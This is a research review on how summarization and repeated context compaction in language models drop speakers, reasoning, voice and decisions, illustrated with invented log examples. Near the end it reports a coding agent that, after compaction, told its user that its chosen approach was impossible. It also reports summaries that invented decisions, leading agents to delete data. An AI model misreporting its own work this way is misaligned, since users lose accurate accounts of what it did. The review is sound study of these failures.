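The order of the source texts can determine whose views a summary includes. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites research in which grouping tweets by dialect could make summaries favor whichever group came first. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) studied the problem in debates, where every passage belongs to a named speaker. They had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches.

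An ordinary similarity score can't reliably show whose views a summary left out. In a toy debate from Cunningham and colleagues, John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste, and Ringo would prefer pastries. A standard score gave 0.71 to a summary that left Ringo out and only 0.62 to a fair paraphrase. Cunningham and colleagues instead had another model read just the summary and reconstruct what each speaker had said, then compared each reconstruction with the original speech. Under this method the paraphrase scored higher, at 0.56 against 0.51. Three experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96 percent of them accurate.

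Cunningham and colleagues compared four ways of writing a summary. The simplest gave the model the whole debate at once. Another added an instruction to give all speakers equal attention, but this had no significant effect on the bias toward certain positions. The other two worked in stages. In the speech-by-speech version, the model summarized each speech under fixed headings, including the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and then combined the results. In the themed version, the model also summarized all the positions together, then all the arguments, and so on, before combining the results.

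The table shows how closely the reconstructions match the speeches of the first, middle, and last speakers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures come from putting the published coefficients into the study's formula.

| Model | Whole debate at once | Speech by speech | Speech by speech, then by theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.47, 0.49, 0.45 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.44, 0.20, 0.21 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
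| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.34, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.17, 0.08, 0.55 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.07, 0.28 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

GPT-5 represented speakers fairly evenly with every method. When they read the whole debate at once, the Claude models strongly favored early speakers, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored late ones and ignored many in the middle. The themed version evened out the differences in all four, partly by representing the favored speakers less well. With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, the first speaker's score fell from 0.46 to 0.38, while the middle speaker's rose from 0.17 to 0.26. The speech-by-speech version helped the Claude models only a little and widened the gap between middle and final speakers in Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

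Working in stages helped here, although merging separate summaries had failed for Wan and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the improvement to their headings, which divide a debate by meaning instead of at arbitrary points. But the speech-by-speech version used the same headings, so they can't be the whole explanation. The studies also measured different things. Wan and colleagues checked whether the summary's sentences were true to the documents, while a speaker's score in the debates depends heavily on whether the summary includes that speaker. A method could therefore include more people while also making more mistakes about them.

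The summaries were biased by party as well as by position. The Claude models represented left-of-center parties better than others, mainly because the summaries included more of what those speakers had said. Phi-4 showed the same bias only after working in stages had reduced the effect of speaking order. Before that, it left out too many speakers for any difference between parties to show. Anyone who corrects for position should therefore check again for missing views.

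### Lines 3 and 4 of the example record

Line 3 reads "Most of the group think it reads belief; I still think it reads the prompt's tone." Each of the two views takes up eight of the sixteen words. The first invented summary mentions only the group's view, so the representation ratio, counted by words, is 2 for the group and 0 for the researcher. Counting people instead makes the same summary look better. If four of the five people in the group think the probe reads belief, their ratio is 1.00 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25, which is close to fair.

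The repairs would not work well on this line either. A prompt that counts opinions might produce "four of the five think it reads belief, and one thinks it reads tone," which keeps the dissent but omits who holds it. Merging the beliefs would produce "it reads belief". Both methods treat the researcher as one of five people, but the summary is meant to preserve this researcher in particular. The reconstruction method of Cunningham and colleagues suits that purpose better. If a model had to reconstruct the researcher's opinion of the probe from the first summary alone, it would find nothing about belief or tone under the researcher's name.

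Line 4, on why the researcher dropped the larger-dataset plan, is missing altogether. The list of twelve points from the record gives a rough plot of coverage by position:

| Part of the record | Points in the summary | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Lines 1 and 2 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Lines 3 and 4 | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Lines 5 and 6 | 2 of 3 | 67% |

Coverage is highest at the end, but six lines are far too few to show that position is the cause. Line 6 is the next step, which most summarizers would keep anywhere in the record. To test whether position explains the loss of line 4, the abandoned plan, a builder could move it to the end of the record and generate several new summaries. If the plan now appears, its position was probably the problem. If it is still missing, the summarizer probably gives abandoned plans low priority.

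A lone dissent, an abandoned plan, or a reason given once in the middle of a long log resembles a minority opinion because it is rare, may be tentative, and differs from the entries around it. This comparison is an inference, since the studies pooled the views of many people and did not test one person's notes. It is also imperfect, because the number of log entries on a subject mostly reflects what the work required, while the number of people who hold a view in a consultation is a reasonable measure of how much space it deserves. A researcher might write 299 entries about runs and reruns and only one about why a larger dataset would hide the failure, yet that one reason could explain half of the other entries.

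Under proportional representation, that entry would get a tenth of a line in a 30-line summary. A safer rule is to mention every one of a researcher's dissents and reasons, and to name whose they are. The builder could find many candidates by searching the log for phrases such as "I still think", "I dropped" and "instead of", then check each one against the summary. The search would miss any unusual belief that the researcher took for granted, as the person who connected tariffs with conversations about race apparently did.

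## Checking whether voice and explicit reasoning survive

A summary can mention every dissent and reason in a researcher's record and still fail to show how the researcher thinks. Suppose it turned line 4 of the example record into "Rejected the larger-dataset plan on methodological grounds." A checker would find the decision and might accept the reason as partly present. But the sentence leaves out the researcher's point, that more data would hide the failure, and it doesn't sound like a particular person. Software can detect some of these changes by counting words.

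### Counting style

People who identify authors by their style rely heavily on function words, such as "the", "of", "but" and "because", which hold a sentence together and depend less on its topic than nouns do. They also count first-person pronouns, contractions, commas and dashes, and measure how varied the vocabulary is. Other counts cover causal connectives, such as "because" and "therefore", and stance, which is where writers place themselves in relation to events ("I saw", "looking back").

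Here is an invented entry from the same researcher's log:

> I stopped trusting the score today because it rose when I broke the labels. I thought the probe was fine. No, that's wrong. I wanted it to be fine. I won't use the score unless it drops on broken labels.

And here is an invented summary of it:

> The score's reliability is uncertain after an increase under label corruption. Further validation is necessary before anyone uses the probe.

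To compare texts of different lengths, divide each count by the number of words and multiply by 100:

| Marker | Entry (40 words) | Summary (20 words) |
|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | 5, or 12.5 per 100 words | 0 |
| "Because" and "unless" | 2, or 5 per 100 words | 0 |

The summary also has three abstract nouns ("reliability", "corruption" and "validation"), while the entry has none. In texts this short, one word changes the rate by several points, so such counts are useful only over many entries. The summary states that the probe needs more validation, which a model would probably have generated anyway, but omits which result would satisfy the researcher.

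### Three models and thirteen markers

Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, tested what language models do to such markers by having GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. The stories averaged 244 words and came from sources such as Reddit posts, oral-history transcripts and written recollections. Each model rewrote every story under three prompts, for a total of 2,700 rewrites. The prompts were to improve the story while preserving its meaning, to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone", and simply to rewrite it.

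Van Nuenen measured the changes with Cohen's d:

d = (average after rewriting − average before) ÷ standard deviation

By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The table gives the averages across the three models for the first prompt.

| Marker | Change | d |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text made up of its 50 most frequent words | −11.5% | −1.76 |
| Share of function words | −8.4% | −1.13 |
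| Vocabulary richness, based on words used only once | +32.7% | +1.74 |
| Vocabulary diversity, based on how soon words repeat | +52.7% | +1.59 |
| Concentration on repeated words | −19.9% | −0.91 |
| Word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| Variety of three-character sequences | +3.2% | +1.37 |
| Commas | +66.6% | +1.40 |
| Dashes | +325.7% | +1.12 |
| Sentence length | +7.1% | +0.33 |
| Emotion words | +14.4% | +0.58 |
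| First-person pronouns | −8.6% | −0.57 |
| Contractions | −31.4% | −0.48 |

All three models moved all 13 markers toward polished, less personal prose. Dropping the word "improve" from the prompt made almost no difference. Asking for the author's voice reduced the average effect size by 32 percent, from 1.11 to 0.76, which is still close to a large effect. GPT-5.4 changed the stories least under both prompts (0.60, falling to 0.37), and Gemini changed them most (1.45, falling to 0.97).

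Asking the models to preserve voice did more to limit what they added than what they removed. It cut the growth in emotion words and word length by about 55 percent, but the loss of first-person pronouns and function words by only 10 to 15 percent. This is discouraging for summaries, which mostly remove things. With Claude, the request made the stories more alike. Differences between stories shrank on 78 percent of 58 style features under the ordinary prompt and on 95 percent when the prompt asked for voice.

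Van Nuenen then tried to match each rewrite to its source by style alone. This worked for 14.3 percent of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7 percent of Claude's and 1.0 percent of Gemini's, against 0.3 percent by chance. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) found a similar effect in an older version of ChatGPT, whose paraphrases pulled every author's style toward its own.

### From "because" to abstract nouns

Five further markers concern how the storytellers explain what happened to them. Causal connectives became rarer, while abstract nouns and phrases of hindsight, such as "I now realize", became more common. Van Nuenen describes this as a move from explicit reasoning to "compressed interpretive abstraction", in which the narrator has already understood everything and no longer shows how.

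| Marker | d, ordinary prompt | d, prompt that asks for voice |
|---|---|---|
| Causal connectives | −0.47 | −0.39 |
| Abstract nouns | +0.58 | +0.14 |
| Phrases of hindsight | +0.49 | +0.33 |
| Clauses about actions or perceptions | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| "I" or "we" followed by an action | −0.29 | −0.20 |

Asking for voice removed most of the added abstraction but restored few of the lost connectives. A builder using such a prompt could therefore get a profile that sounds more natural but still lacks the researcher's reasons.

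In one of the quoted stories, for example, the writer had messaged a stranger who seemed unhappy, "not because I knew them, but because I genuinely love to keep everyone" happy. Claude, instructed to preserve the voice, replaced this with a denial that the concern was "born from friendship or obligation" and a mention of an "almost instinctive need". Van Nuenen quotes the passage as an example of literary flourish, but Claude also changed the explanation. It dropped both uses of "because" and turned something the writer loves to do into a need. A model predicting whether this person would message another stranger on a bad day could give different answers depending on which version it read.

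But the counts are only a rough measure of reasoning. GPT-5.4 changed "As I've left school, I don't have many friends" to "Since leaving school, I have not had many friends." Leaving school is the reason in the first sentence, but mainly the time the problem began in the second. Van Nuenen's list of causal connectives includes "since", so a simple word count could record this loss of reasoning as an increase.

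Van Nuenen also counted connectives per sentence, but the models changed the number and length of the sentences. Claude added about nine sentences to the average story, and new sentences without connectives lower the rate even if the original connectives all remain. When the prompt asked for voice, GPT-5.4 and Claude wrote shorter sentences than the originals, which also lowers the rate. The counting method may therefore explain some of the connectives' apparent resistance to that prompt. A count per 100 words would help settle this.

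Van Nuenen argues that the rewrites changed form more than content, because software that compares meaning gave them an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 with the originals. That score can't rule out lost reasoning, since a story that loses one "because" clause can still be about the same breakup. The summary of the toy debate also looked similar to its source, even though it left out Ringo.

### Edits that change the argument

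Reasoning can also change while the connectives stay in place. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku edit 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. The models received the same expert feedback the students had used for their own revisions, so the team could compare the two sets of edits.

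One student wrote that "perhaps America is not ready", since the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, wrote that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently, since the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The new reason undermines the conclusion, but counting connectives would not reveal the error because both versions use "since". The edit also removed "perhaps".

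Abdulhai and colleagues report that models frequently changed conclusions, although this part of their analysis relies on examples. They did count grammatical changes, and found that models told to make minimal edits cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 percent. The students' own revisions typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5 percent.

In a separate trial, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. Among those who had it write much of their text, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9 percent higher than among people without access to it. These heavy users found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were as satisfied as everyone else. People who only consulted the model for information or advice wrote essays much like the group without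 it. Participants with access chose how much to rely on the model, so those with weaker opinions may have used it more.

Some results seem to contradict the idea that models strip out reasoning. The edited essays about cars scored higher on a word-based measure of analytical writing. In the trial, heavy users of the model relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while people without a model drew more on personal experience. The models may be replacing one kind of argument with another. That is a serious problem in a researcher's profile, because an argument supplied by the model is harder to notice than a missing one.

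### Traces of a native language

Rewriting also weakens traces that people leave unintentionally. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained language models to predict an author's native language, or variety of English, from a paper's abstract. There were eight possible answers, so random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. Their best model was right 72.8 percent of the time for computational linguistics papers published up to 2015 and 63.3 percent for those from 2023 to 2025.

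Most of the decline in accuracy came before ChatGPT. The drop between the first period and 2016–2022 was statistically significant, but the later drop was not. Utami and Sasano suspect that better machine translation started the trend. When they had recent language models rewrite the abstracts, accuracy fell more than it had over the whole period studied. They inferred native languages from names and affiliations, so some labels may be wrong.

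A researcher shares a native language with millions of people, and losing its traces would hardly change what an emulation believes. The study matters more as a warning that published papers may have lost some of their author's style before anyone summarizes them. Private notes are probably a better source for voice, as they are for hedges.

### Style after summarizing

All of these studies test rewriting, in which a model can keep every sentence. A summary has to drop most sentences, so the losses could be larger. They could also be smaller if the summarizer copies some sentences word for word.

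The most direct comparison comes from *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), which trained software to identify which of five chatbots had written a text. The software was right 97.8 percent of the time on the original texts, 91.4 percent after another model had paraphrased them, and 58.1 percent after a model had summarized them in one paragraph, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Summarizing erased more of the clues to authorship than paraphrasing did. The remaining clues probably reflect what each chatbot wrote about as well as how it wrote.

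Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test on human authors, in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*. They wanted to share students' forum posts without revealing who wrote them. A model reduced each post to bullet points, and a second model rebuilt the post from those. In some versions the second model also had a template, which kept the student's connectives, hedges and punctuation but blanked out the academic content. The full method added example posts in a similar style. The table shows how similar the rebuilt posts from one university were to the originals, on a scale where 100 means identical.

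| Rebuilt from | Meaning | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | 79.0 | −14.6 |
| Bullet points and template | 86.6 | 7.9 |
| Bullet points, template and example posts | 87.4 | 85.3 |

The bullet points preserved much of the meaning but almost none of the style. Style survived somewhat better on posts from two other sources, with scores of 15.6 and 42.2 for bullet points without examples. These figures probably overstate what an ordinary summary would lose, because Li and colleagues deliberately tuned the summarizer to remove style.

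They also tested whether software could still identify the student. Its score for ranking the right author was 70 times chance for the university's original posts and 22 times chance for posts rebuilt from bullet points and the template. Some of that signal presumably came from the template and some from the topic. They didn't test posts rebuilt from bullet points alone, so the results don't show how much of an author's identity a summary preserves by itself.

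Ordinary summaries also change who is speaking. De Souza, Barbosa and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Through Signs*, compared AI summaries of three academic papers. Two systems given no special instructions always switched to the third person, as in "the author argues". Claude stayed in the first person, following detailed instructions that included keeping the source's wording in dense passages. The uninstructed summaries used a more varied vocabulary, but they were only about half as long as Claude's, and shorter texts repeat fewer words. The comparison is more a demonstration than a test, because it covers only three papers and the people who designed the instructions wrote the commentary.

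*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that models' summaries have simpler sentences and less varied vocabulary than people's, but it did not compare either kind of summary with the source author's style. Nobody appears to have summarized one person's writings in the ordinary way and measured how much of their style and stated reasoning remained. Even the finding that conversational hedges become rarer in summaries is based on many speakers rather than one.

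### Markers that carry thinking

For an emulated researcher, the useful question about each marker is whether its loss would change what the model answers. Punctuation, contractions, spelling and favorite words mostly identify the writer. If a summary turns "I won't use it" into "I will not use it", the researcher's decision is the same. Other markers carry part of the thought:

- "Because" connects a decision to its reason. Without the reason, a model can't tell when the researcher would decide differently.
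- "Unless" and "if" state what would change the researcher's mind.
- "I still think" and "I won't" commit the researcher to a view or a choice. "Further validation is necessary" commits nobody.
- "No, that's wrong" shows which first thought the researcher rejected. A summary that keeps only the final view hides the correction, along with the kind of mistake the researcher watches for.

The usual word counts do not separate words that show reasoning or commitment from words that don't, so a checker also has to read the sentences. "Because" and "unless" are function words, but so are "the" and "of", so a fall in the share of function words could mean lost reasons or just fewer articles. Similarly, "I" marks a view the researcher holds in "I still think it reads the prompt's tone", but only records who did the work in "I reran it on Friday".

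Line 4 of the example record, "I dropped the larger-dataset plan because it would hide the failure I want to see," has an obvious reasoning marker. If a summary gives only "methodological grounds" for rejecting the plan, the model will probably supply a common reason, such as cost or poor data quality. It might then recommend a larger dataset as soon as someone offers a cheap, clean one, even though the researcher's objection would still apply.

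Line 5, "Before trusting a metric I look for a case it should fail on," expresses reasoning without the word "because". "Before" puts the test ahead of the trust, and "should fail" requires a prediction. The summary "Values rigorous metric validation" would lose both, and a search for causal connectives such as "because" would not detect the loss. The summary "Looks for a case a metric should fail on before trusting it" keeps both and drops only the "I", which does no harm in a profile that already names the researcher.

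A builder who searches the log for dissents should therefore also search for "because", "unless", "if" and "before", and check that the summary keeps what each word connects. Copying the whole clause is safer than asking for a summary that keeps the voice in general, because that request saved few connectives.

### Whether the rest is decoration

A builder with limited space has a good reason to drop a researcher's punctuation and favorite words if they convey nothing about the researcher's beliefs. A colleague can restate a researcher's argument in completely different prose and still predict what the researcher will think of a new experiment. Keeping the style could even mislead users, who may assume that a copy with the right dashes and catchphrases also has the right opinions.

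Style may be worth keeping because a language model continues whatever text it has, and the wording may affect what sort of person it imitates. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), software that guesses personal traits from writing rated authors as older and as having stronger moral concerns after language models had rewritten their texts. If an emulation responds to wording in a similar way, a profile in polished assistant prose could push it toward the default answer even when every listed belief is correct. This is a guess, because classifying an author is a different task from answering as one.

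It is also unclear how well models use these cues. According to *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), they still struggled to imitate the implicit style of everyday writers. An experiment that replaced people's interviews with bullet points is relevant to whether wording helps a model predict their answers, and it belongs with the tests of beliefs. A cleaner test would be to give a model two profiles with the same beliefs and reasons, one in the researcher's own words and one in standard prose, and compare its answers from each with the researcher's.

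Until someone runs that test, a profile can keep a little of the style without taking up much space. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) found that even simple descriptions of an author's style help a model work out who wrote a text. Li and colleagues found that, for writing in a style, examples convey things that instructions do not. A profile could therefore include a few of the researcher's log entries word for word. If the builder picks entries that also contain a reason or a self-correction, such as the one about the broken labels, the same 40 words can preserve both the voice and the thinking.

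## Summarizing the same record again and again

Most of the losses described so far came from summarizing a text once. After several rounds of compaction, an emulated researcher works from summaries of summaries, because the model writes each new summary from the previous one and whatever has happened since.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, express this as a rule for updating the text that a model sees. Call that text z, the model's next action a, the result of the action o, and the length limit B. At each step, the software adds the action and its result to the text:

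z̄ₜ₊₁ = zₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

It then checks the length:

zₜ₊₁ = z̄ₜ₊₁ if z̄ₜ₊₁ fits within B
zₜ₊₁ = C(z̄ₜ₊₁; B) if it does not

The sign ⊕ joins two texts, and C is the summarizer. After C runs, its output is the only history available to the model and to every later summary.

### Losses that no later step can repair

Suppose two researchers keep identical logs about a probe that detects lies in small models, except that one gives it a 30 percent chance of working elsewhere and the other gives it 90 percent. A summarizer could turn both logs into "The probe detects lies in small models." *KVMEM* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, if two different histories H₁ and H₂ have the same summary, C(H₁) = C(H₂), a model that has only the summary cannot answer any question that depends on the difference. Using a more capable model or writing the second summary more carefully would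 not recover the difference.

*ConCise* (2026) makes a similar argument from information theory. Each new summary can keep or lose information about a fact from an earlier round, but it cannot add any unless the fact is brought back in from outside. A coding agent, a model that writes and tests software in many steps, can often recover a fact by reopening a file. But a private estimate, such as the 30 percent in line 1, may exist only in the log.

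The summarizer also has to choose what to keep before anyone has asked a question. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) shows that this is a disadvantage, because a summary written in advance has to divide its space among all the likely questions, while one written for a known question can use all of its space for the answer. The disadvantage is large for an emulated researcher, because users may ask it about almost anything.

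### The arithmetic of repeated loss

If each item in a record has the same chance p of surviving a round of summarizing, the share left after n rounds is pⁿ. At p = 0.9, a single summary looks good because it keeps nine items in ten, but after ten rounds only about 35 percent of the items remain (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

Real items differ in how likely they are to survive each round of summarizing. Suppose half have a 0.99 probability of surviving each round and the other half have a 0.7 probability. All of these rates are invented.

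| Rounds | Durable items left | Fragile items left | All items left | Durable share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 49% | 74% | 67% |
| 5 | 95% | 17% | 56% | 85% |
| 10 | 90% | 3% | 47% | 97% |

After five rounds, 56 percent of the record remains, and about 85 percent of what remains is durable. If task state is durable and reasons are fragile, a record that began as an even mix of the two is now mostly task state. Total coverage is a poor way to detect this change. It falls by 44 points in the first five rounds and by only 9 in the next five, so the record seems to stabilize just as the last fragile items disappear.

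*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls the process "summarization drift" and warns that it leaves an agent with a sanitized, generic version of its history. Changes in wording can also build up, as when sentences about X-rays became more and more certain over five paraphrases.

### Survival rates in real runs

According to Colaco and Lahjouji, almost nobody measures repeated compaction, although agents do it all the time. They predict that errors will grow faster than the number of summaries if the original text is gone, and stay constant if the model can fetch it back.

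*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) provides some of the missing figures. It tracks the entries that an agent's summaries listed under "Decisions" and "Open TODOs". Among entries that the agent's tools or an earlier summary had established, 22.6 percent were still there one summary later, 14.4 percent after two, 10.1 percent after three and 6.6 percent after four. Entries that survived the first round had about a two-in-three chance of surviving each later one, which resembles the mix of fragile and durable items in the table. If every round had kept only 22.6 percent of entries, 0.3 percent would have remained after four.

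These figures overstate the harm. Min and Chen matched entries by their text, so a reworded entry usually counted as lost. Finished tasks should also come off a to-do list, and the summarizer's prompt included an instruction to remove stale details.

Loss can also be sudden. Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, showed Claude Haiku 4.5 ten facts once, among them a build-freeze code and a rollback deadline, then deleted the file they came from and had the model audit code. All ten facts were gone at the first summary, and they were missing from 106 of the 108 summaries in the run. The audit did not need them, so dropping them made sense if the summary was meant only to serve that task. A researcher's opinion on a subject outside the current task could be lost for the same reason.

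A model may notice that a fact is gone. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a Claude model had a text containing 2,000 facts about drugs, which was then shortened to about a thirty-seventh of its length. When asked about 20 of the facts, the model answered 8 correctly and said it no longer had the other 12. An emulated researcher that has lost an opinion, however, is more likely to fill the gap with the default answer.

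### Summaries that vary from run to run

The same history does not always produce the same summary. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarize the same conversation ten times at each of several lengths. They measured how much the summaries varied in length (the standard deviation as a percentage of the average) and how similar they were in meaning (on a scale where 1 means identical).

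| Model | Variation in length, 4,000 tokens | Variation in length, 96,000 tokens | Similarity, 4,000 tokens | Similarity, 96,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 25% | 43% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 20% | 69% | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 85% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 172% | 0.73 | 0.49 |

All four models were much less consistent at the longest length than at the shortest, though the variation did not rise steadily. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was only 26 percent at 64,000 tokens. Because of this inconsistency, two copies of an emulated researcher could start from the same log, compact it once, and carry on with different beliefs.

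The summaries also grew far more slowly than the conversation. When the input increased 48-fold, from about 2,000 tokens to 98,000, the average summary only tripled in length, falling from 48 percent of the input to 3 percent. Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a "concise" one made little difference. These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may follow instructions about length better.

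Cim and colleagues got more control by dividing the conversation into blocks. A separate model call summarizes each block, with all the earlier blocks as context, and the software joins the results in order. More blocks give a longer summary. Cim and colleagues recommend blocks of about 4,000 tokens, since summaries of texts that short varied least.

### How a summary changes later work

Even one summary can affect whether an agent succeeds. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) kept the same coding agent, GLM-4.7-Flash, and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent fixed 49.0 percent of a set of software bugs with the weakest summarizer, 50.5 percent when it wrote its own summaries, and 55.5 percent when Qwen3.5-27B wrote them. Each attempt averaged about one summary.

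They then trained models to write summaries and do the task together, rewarding both for a successful result. The trained GLM-4.7-Flash fixed 56.0 percent of the bugs. They chose not to reward summary quality separately, because a hand-made measure might not capture which details the agent needs. This makes sense for fixing bugs, but the reward would give a summarizer no reason to keep a researcher's opinion that never affected whether a bug was fixed.

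Repeated summaries also make agents less reliable. Min and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks with simulated apps. With its full history, the agent completed 94.0 percent of the tasks at least once in two tries and 77.4 percent both times. With summaries from a widely used prompt, it completed 83.3 percent at least once and 59.5 percent both times. The share of tasks it completed in one try but not the other therefore rose from 16.6 to 23.8 percent.

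One experiment tested how much information about recent events a summary preserves by comparing the agent's likely next actions under different versions of its history. The difference was measured as a distance, which is 0 when each action is equally likely under both versions. Compared with the full history, the distance was 0.149 when the agent had the old summary plus the recent events word for word, 0.233 when a new summary covered those events, and 0.289 when they were left out. By this measure, the new summary preserved only about 40 percent of the effect of reading the recent events in full.

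The agent could look up any forgotten fact in the apps. In that setting, deleting the oldest text worked as well as summarizing it except at the tightest length limit, where the agent passed 72.8 percent of tasks with summaries and 42.2 percent with deletion. Deletion would be much worse for a researcher's log, where the old entries may be the only source of a fact.

### Checking a summary against the next steps

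An agent normally stops while the summary is being written, then continues from the summary alone. If the summary is wrong, the agent's next steps will be consistent with the mistake, so they can't reveal it. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by letting the agent continue with the original history while another call writes the summary. A judge then checks whether the summary preserves what the agent went on to do and whether it contains the facts the agent used. If either check fails, the system corrects the summary before the agent starts to use it.

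In their tests, about 90 percent of the failures that summaries caused were omissions. In one case, the agent had three candidates for a name and had partly verified Tom, the right answer. The summary listed only the other two, and the agent never went back to Tom.

Most errors showed up quickly. In web searches, 97 percent affected the next step. In coding, 60 percent affected the next step and 88 percent appeared within three steps, about as many as the agent usually completed while waiting for the summary. In tests with fairly small models, the method raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points and cut running time by up to 39.7 percent.

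Slipstream protects whatever the next few steps use, which in the example record would be the rerun with shuffled labels. The researcher might not choose a new metric for another month, so a summary could omit line 5, the habit of looking for a case that a metric should fail on, and still pass.

### Decisions, reasons and rejected options

Few studies separate losses by kind of content, but compaction prompts at least show what developers ask for. Min and Chen collected 29 of these prompts from popular agent systems. Developers ask for facts in 23 of them, decisions in 18, remaining work in 17, and the reasons behind the decisions in only 9.

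Advice on good summaries also emphasizes the task. *You don't need long context* (2026) found that the summaries that best preserved accuracy repeated the original task almost word for word, described what the agent was doing and intended to do next, and included the plan, completion criteria and other material it would need. It also warns that compaction can lose a user's preferences. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a design that keeps constraints, open decisions and completed work but deliberately discards the exploration that led to them. A log of that exploration would contain remarks such as a researcher's "No, that's wrong" or an explanation of why a larger dataset was a bad idea.

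*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) comes closest to measuring a lost decision. Woolford and Suzuki found a session in which a coding agent had to stop a program from adding unwanted line breaks to copied text. The agent concluded that it could intercept the program's copy function and decided to do so, but compaction happened before it had written the code. Afterwards it built a workaround and told the user that the original approach was impossible.

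Woolford and Suzuki restored the session to the moment before compaction and ran it forward many times:

| What replaced the history | Runs that kept to the decision |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no compaction) | 15 of 15 |
| The agent's visible messages word for word, plus a search tool | 24 of 35 |
| A shortened extract, plus a search tool | 12 of 35 |
| An ordinary summary | 13 of 35 |

None of the three replacements contained the decision, because the agent had stated it only in its private reasoning. The word-for-word record still helped, apparently because the messages after the decision showed where the agent was heading. It helped even when the search tool could not search the private reasoning (40 of 70 runs).

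Most runs that changed course returned to a doubt the agent had already settled. Six of the 15 agents without compaction raised similar doubts, but they still had the answer in context. After compaction, an agent had lost the answer but could easily find the doubt again by reading the code. Of the 35 ordinary summaries, 26 made this worse because they contained the flat claim that the chosen approach could not work, which some agents then treated as something they had confirmed themselves. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the agent, the word-for-word record preserved the decision in 14 of 20 runs and the ordinary summary in none.

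This is a single case, which Woolford and Suzuki found because compaction had gone wrong there, so its rates do not apply to decisions in general. They also designed the method that did best. But line 4 of the example record has the same structure: a question that will come up again with any model, and an answer that is easy to lose. If the answer is lost, an emulated researcher could reverse the decision and believe that the researcher had approved the change.

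### A filter for unsupported reasoning

Because summarizers are prompted to include plans and decisions, a summary mixes things that happened with things the summarizer inferred. Min and Chen propose removing the inferences with a method called source-judged compaction. A separate model estimates the chance that each entry in a new summary contains information from a tool's output or the previous summary. The software deletes every entry that scores below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged.

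They had good reason to try this. Across 667 summaries, the judge found no such source for 3 percent of exact identifiers, 21 percent of decisions, 68 percent of open to-dos and 86 percent of pending user requests. When they traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure, they found that 29 of those actions followed a specific summary entry, and that 22 of the 29 entries had no support in any tool's output.

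In one task, a user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today." The summary turned this into a decision to omit meditation, so the agent deleted the line instead of changing the answer to "no". When the filter removed the invented decision, the agent went back to the user's own words and got the task right in all three runs.

The filter deleted between 13 and 21 percent of entries and cost less than a fifth of a cent per task. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, the share of tasks that the agent completed in all three runs rose from 64.3 to 73.2 percent, compared with 78.6 percent without compaction. The other three settings gained between 2.1 and 7.1 points.

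But when Min and Chen checked the entries without a source, 90.6 percent were correct, almost the same as the 92.2 percent of entries with one. The agent could do without the correct entries because it could still see the user's instruction and work out the next step again.

An emulated researcher may not be able to do that, because most of the example record consists of judgments that no tool produced. This is an inference, since nobody has tried the filter on a person's record. The filter would keep the 41 flagged lies in line 2, which came from running the probe. It could delete the 30 percent estimate, the view that the probe reads tone, and the habit of looking for a failing case, which came from the researcher. Line 4 might survive if it mentioned a detail from a tool's output, since the filter kept 84 to 93 percent of decisions. The filter deleted the most at the first compaction,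 before any earlier summary could count as a source, so a belief would be most likely to be lost the first time it was summarized.

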